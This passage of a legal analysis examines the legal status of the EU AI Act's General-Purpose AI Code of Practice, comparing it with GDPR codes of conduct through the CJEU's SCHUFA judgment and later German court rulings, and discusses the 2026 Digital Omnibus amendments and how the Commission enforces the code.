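Providers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. They attended separate workshops, while most other participants met the chairs only in four plenary sessions, where few could speak. Peukert, who helped run the process, replies that Article 56 gives providers the leading role and lets other groups "support the process". Only providers carry the duties and can sign the code, and they know the technology best. The chairs were also free to meet anyone else who asked.

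These are good reasons to consult providers closely, but weaker grounds for giving copyright holders less time on the copyright chapter. The two sides want opposite things from that chapter, and under the Act the AI Office is supposed to take account of everyone affected.

It is also hard to say who is responsible for the text. The chairs wrote it, the AI Office advised them, the providers decided whether to sign, and the Commission and the AI Board assessed the result. Nobody held a formal vote. Peukert argues that the support of so many parties gives the code fairly solid legitimacy, but concedes that accountability remains unclear. A GDPR code at least has an owner whom members and critics can hold to account.

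Critics disagree about whether lobbying weakened the code. The industry association CCIA complained that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). Civil society groups and copyright holders saw improvements but remained dissatisfied, according to Marcelin and Apraxine. The Parliament's lead members on the Act acknowledged intense lobbying but thought the compromise kept the core protections.

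Both sides had an interest in complaining, so their complaints don't show that the text is balanced. Peukert gives a more informative account, arguing that the published text already respected the red lines of all the main actors, because otherwise the signatures and the official assessment could not have followed within three weeks. Providers evidently had real influence, but this doesn't show which safeguards they removed, if any. The chairs are best placed to explain the changes, but they have signed a confidentiality declaration that runs until July 2030.

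## What following a code proves in law

Microsoft signed the GPAI Code and Meta refused, but the AI Act imposes the same duties on both. Signing changes only how a company can show that it meets them. A code could, in principle, have any of three legal effects. Following it may be evidence of compliance, which an authority must consider but can find insufficient. Following it may create a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authority. Or the code may be binding, so that breaking it is itself a breach of the law, even for a company that never agreed to it.

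Following a GDPR code is only evidence of compliance. Under Article 24(3), membership is an "element" in demonstrating compliance, and under Article 83(2)(j) it can affect whether an authority imposes a fine and how large the fine is. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so even a modest reduction could be worth more than years of membership fees. However, Article 83 does not guarantee that membership helps, and an authority could hold it against a company that ignored the code.

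Codes of practice have much the same status under the AI Act. Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate that they meet the general duties, and Article 55(2) repeats the rule for models with systemic risk. Both apply only until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard receives a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. Article 53(4) contains both rules, so lawmakers evidently meant codes to have the weaker effect. No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so providers cannot yet obtain the presumption.

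*The AI Act's GPAI Code* is therefore wrong to say that signatories of an adequate code receive a presumption of conformity. The negotiators had dropped that rule from the draft of November 2023. In July 2026, Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirmed that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, ignores a request for information, or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Breaking such a commitment is not itself a ground for a fine, so a signatory that departs from the code but meets its duties in another way has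 not broken the law.

### The SCHUFA judgment

An approved code may offer little protection, as German credit agencies have already found. People who go through insolvency in Germany can be discharged from their remaining debts, and the public insolvency register shows the discharge for six months. SCHUFA, a major credit agency, copied these entries and kept them for three years. The German credit agencies' association had set that period in its code of conduct, which the data protection authority of North Rhine-Westphalia had approved in 2018.

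Two people with such entries asked the data protection commissioner of Hesse to order SCHUFA to delete them. The commissioner refused, and they sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 7 December 2023 in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22*.

SCHUFA relied on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a company to process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the interests of the person concerned do not outweigh it. The CJEU accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a customer is likely to repay, which EU consumer credit law obliges them to check.

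The Court considered necessity and the balance of interests together when it assessed the length of storage. Reliable credit data reduce fraud and uncertainty, which weighed in SCHUFA's favour. But a record of a discharge counts against the person, can make it harder to meet basic needs, and does more harm the longer an agency keeps it. The German legislature had also decided that after six months the person's interests prevail over the public's interest in access. A discharge is meant to let people return to economic life, and it would fail to do so if private agencies kept using data that the state had deleted. The Court therefore held that storage beyond six months was unlawful and that agencies had to erase the data as soon as possible. It left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether SCHUFA could keep a parallel copy during the six months.

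The Court turned to the code only after reaching this result. It reasoned that codes of conduct exist to specify how the GDPR applies, so a code cannot set conditions for lawful processing that differ from those in Article 6(1). A code that leads to a different outcome from the balance that Article 6(1)(f) requires "cannot be taken into account" in that balance. The three-year rule therefore carried no weight, although a competent authority had examined and approved it.

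The Court also held that national courts must be able to review a supervisory authority's binding decisions in full, a point it stressed in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (CJEU, 2023). A court therefore need not defer to a regulator that finds nothing wrong with a company's conduct. The agencies' own code already stated on its third page that it could not replace a missing legal basis, as the law firm Ashurst points out.

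A code can matter in court because many GDPR duties leave room for more than one lawful answer, and a code can settle on one of them. The agencies ran into difficulty because German law already contained a figure of six months, and their code had a much longer one.

### What German courts say about the revised code

The credit agencies revised their code, and the Hesse commissioner approved the new version with effect from 1 January 2025. The next dispute concerned a different kind of data, records of unpaid bills that creditors report directly to SCHUFA. Under the revised code, an agency may keep such a record for three years after the debtor pays. The period falls to 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days of the report, has had no further defaults and has no adverse entries in the public registers.

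In April 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne extended the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment to these data. The claimant had left three debts unpaid between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. The public debtor register deletes an entry once the debtor pays, and the court held that SCHUFA must do the same. It awarded the claimant €500 in damages, according to heise online's *Credit data storage*.

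Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned this ruling on 18 December 2025, in case I ZR 97/25. SCHUFA had received the information from creditors, not from a register, so longer storage did not undermine any register's deletion period. The judges accepted that an agency may use standard storage periods if it takes sufficient account of individual circumstances, and they called the revised code a "generally appropriate balance of interests", in heise online's translation. But a debtor must be able to show special circumstances that justify earlier deletion. The court sent the case back to Cologne to establish whether the claimant had any.

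Special circumstances may be hard to prove. Five days later, the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) applied the ruling when it announced, in the order *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (2025), that it intended to dismiss a debtor's appeal. The man had paid off two old debts in March 2024 and wanted a mortgage. He explained that he had made careless decisions when he was young and earned little. The judges replied that most debtors want credit and that he had given no details of his past or present income. They suggested that an exception might apply to someone who fell behind only because their own debtor had unexpectedly failed to pay, and who then quickly settled the debt.

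In this case the code had considerable practical force. SCHUFA could apply the three-year period to everyone, and individuals had to show why it should not apply to them. The result does not contradict the CJEU, because no statute set a shorter period for data that creditors report. But it shows that a code's effect depends heavily on whether judges see a gap in the law that the code can fill, and the Cologne and federal judges disagreed on that point.

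The federal judges also remarked that following an approved code can carry considerable weight when a court assesses compliance and liability for damages, according to Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management with landmark data retention* (2026). They did not need this remark to decide the case, so it binds no other court. Freshfields, a law firm writing for businesses, calls the judgment "a clear safe harbour", which is too strong because the rule has an exception that can lead to damages. The firm also reports that higher courts in Koblenz and Frankfurt intend to follow the judgment on storage periods.

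The dispute is also ongoing. Hartmann (2026) reports in *Lange Speicherung von Daten* that in August 2026 an Austrian digital rights association was preparing a collective action against SCHUFA over its storage of old data. SCHUFA maintains that it is acting lawfully. The CJEU could still take a stricter view of creditors' reports than the German judges did.

### Whether a court could set the GPAI Code aside

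The CJEU's reasoning would apply to the GPAI Code with little change. The court reasoned from the purpose of codes of conduct, and codes of practice have the same purpose under Article 56 of the AI Act. A code of practice cannot reduce what Articles 53 and 55 require, just as a credit agencies' code cannot change Article 6 of the GDPR. A favourable assessment by the Commission would not bind the CJEU either, because the court has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under Article 101 and can cancel, reduce or increase them.

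Such a case would be harder to bring to court, though. The two people in the SCHUFA case had a right to complain about their own data and to sue when the regulator turned them down. The AI Act gives no express right to sue the AI Office if it does nothing about a complaint. The Commission is also unlikely to fine a company for faithfully following a code that the Commission organised and found adequate. If it did, the company could argue that it had relied on that finding.

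A conflict is more likely to come through copyright law. Suppose a publisher sues a provider in a national court for copying its website, and the provider replies that its web crawlers followed the code's copyright chapter. If the court decides that copyright law also protects a form of opt-out that the code does not cover, following the code will be no defence. Article 53 requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, so the ruling would probably expose a gap in the code as well. As in the SCHUFA case, the judges could measure the code against a separate law.

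The safety and security chapter is less exposed because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no number or threshold comparable to the six months in German insolvency law. A court would probably treat the chapter much as the German federal judges treated the revised credit code, as a reasonable default that may not suit every case. The court might be less lenient if a model posed a serious risk that the experts had not foreseen in 2025 and the provider did nothing because the code did not mention it.

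### When an AI code counts as approved

For most of the GPAI Code's first year, it was uncertain whether it had even this limited effect. Under Article 53(4), a provider that does not follow an "approved" code or a harmonised standard must show that it complies by other adequate means. But the original Article 56(6) contained two procedures, and it was unclear which counted as approval. In the first, the adequacy assessment, the AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published the result. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code by an implementing act and give it general validity.

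On a literal reading of the AI Act, only an implementing act counts as approval, and the Commission appears never to have adopted one for the GPAI Code. Companies could therefore have signed the code without gaining any legal benefit. The Commission's FAQ seemed to support this reading, but guidelines it published eight days after the code said instead that providers could rely on a code once the AI Office and the Board had assessed it as adequate. Both bodies gave the GPAI Code a favourable assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

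The Commission's later position made more sense, because a GDPR code can serve as evidence without general validity, and it would have been odd for the AI Act to require the more formal procedure for the same modest effect. But the assessments cover only the text of the code, so a company still has to show that it does what the text requires.

### General validity and its repeal

The AI Act did not define "general validity", and the term allowed at least three readings. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* compares it to German labour law, where the state can extend a collective agreement to every employer in an industry. On this reading, the Commission could have made the code binding on all providers, including those that had refused to sign. Companies then could not have gained an advantage by staying out while their competitors accepted closer scrutiny.

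Under a more cautious reading, the code remained a means of demonstrating compliance but became the only one the Commission would accept. Non-signatories would have lost the right to propose alternatives, so the code would have been close to binding in practice. This reading fits the wording of the Act better, because nothing in Article 56 turned a code's commitments into legal duties. But it was in tension with Article 53(4), which expressly allows other adequate means.

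The narrowest reading gave "general validity" its GDPR meaning, effect across the EU. That would have been the safest choice for a voluntary instrument but, with the Commission as the only supervisor, the power to grant general validity would have had almost no purpose. Practice under the GDPR does not help in choosing between the readings, because the Commission appears never to have given a GDPR code general validity.

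Article 56(6) of the AI Act originally let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity within the EU. Lawmakers ended the argument over this power in July 2026 by abolishing it, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 56(6).

| | Original Article 56(6) | Article 56(6) since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy assessment | AI Office and AI Board together | Commission, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion |
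| Approval by implementing act | Possible | Removed |
| General validity | Possible | Removed |

Moving the assessment from the AI Office to the Commission makes little difference in itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 3 already treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The member states lost more influence, because their representatives on the AI Board used to share in the assessment and now only give an opinion, and the national experts who would have voted on an implementing act no longer have a role in approving codes.

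Under Recital 41, the EU should lay down harmonised conditions only where strictly necessary. Because codes of practice have "limited legal effect", the European Parliament and Council saw no strict need for a formal act to approve them. This is a good reason to drop approval but a weaker one to drop general validity, which might have given a code a much stronger effect. The recital does not mention general validity. The Commission can no longer extend a successful code to a company like Meta, and it cannot adopt common rules instead while the code is adequate.

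The recital also supports the Commission's view of approval, because it confirms that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. The drafting is untidy. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the Act no longer contains a procedure by that name. The recital cites Article 54(2) for the rule on models with systemic risk, but that rule is in Article 55(2), and Article 54 concerns the representatives that providers from outside the EU must appoint. A court would probably recognise the slip. Anything written about Article 56(6) before July 2026, including *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes the repealed text.

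The same regulation removed formal approval for codes on AI-generated content. The Commission now assesses whether following such a code is "adequate to ensure compliance" with the duties to mark and label content. Recital 41 rules out a presumption of conformity for both these codes and the GPAI Code, even though this test sounds stronger than the one for the GPAI Code, which is whether the code covers the relevant duties. Article 50 has no counterpart to Article 53(4), so signatories of the content code have a less explicit right to use it as evidence.

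### Signatories, other providers and enforcement

The Commission gives more weight to signing a code than the Act requires. In its July 2025 guidelines, it said it would trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments. It may also reduce fines for companies that have kept them. A provider that signs only some chapters doesn't get these benefits for the others.

Other providers must report to the AI Office how they comply and can expect more requests for information. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which a company compares its own measures with those in an adequate code. This is reasonable, because the AI Office knows less about how these companies work. But it also makes the GPAI Code the standard for companies that rejected it, which brings the code closer to a binding rule for them than its legal status suggests. Meta, for example, does not have to adopt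 the code's measures, but it may have to explain, measure by measure, why its own are just as good.

By early December 2026, four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, no fine or formal finding of infringement against a provider of a general-purpose model appeared to be public. The July regulation requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, but it sets no budget or number of staff. Until the Commission takes a decision that a provider can challenge in court, how much signing the code counts in a contested case will depend on the Commission's stated policy.
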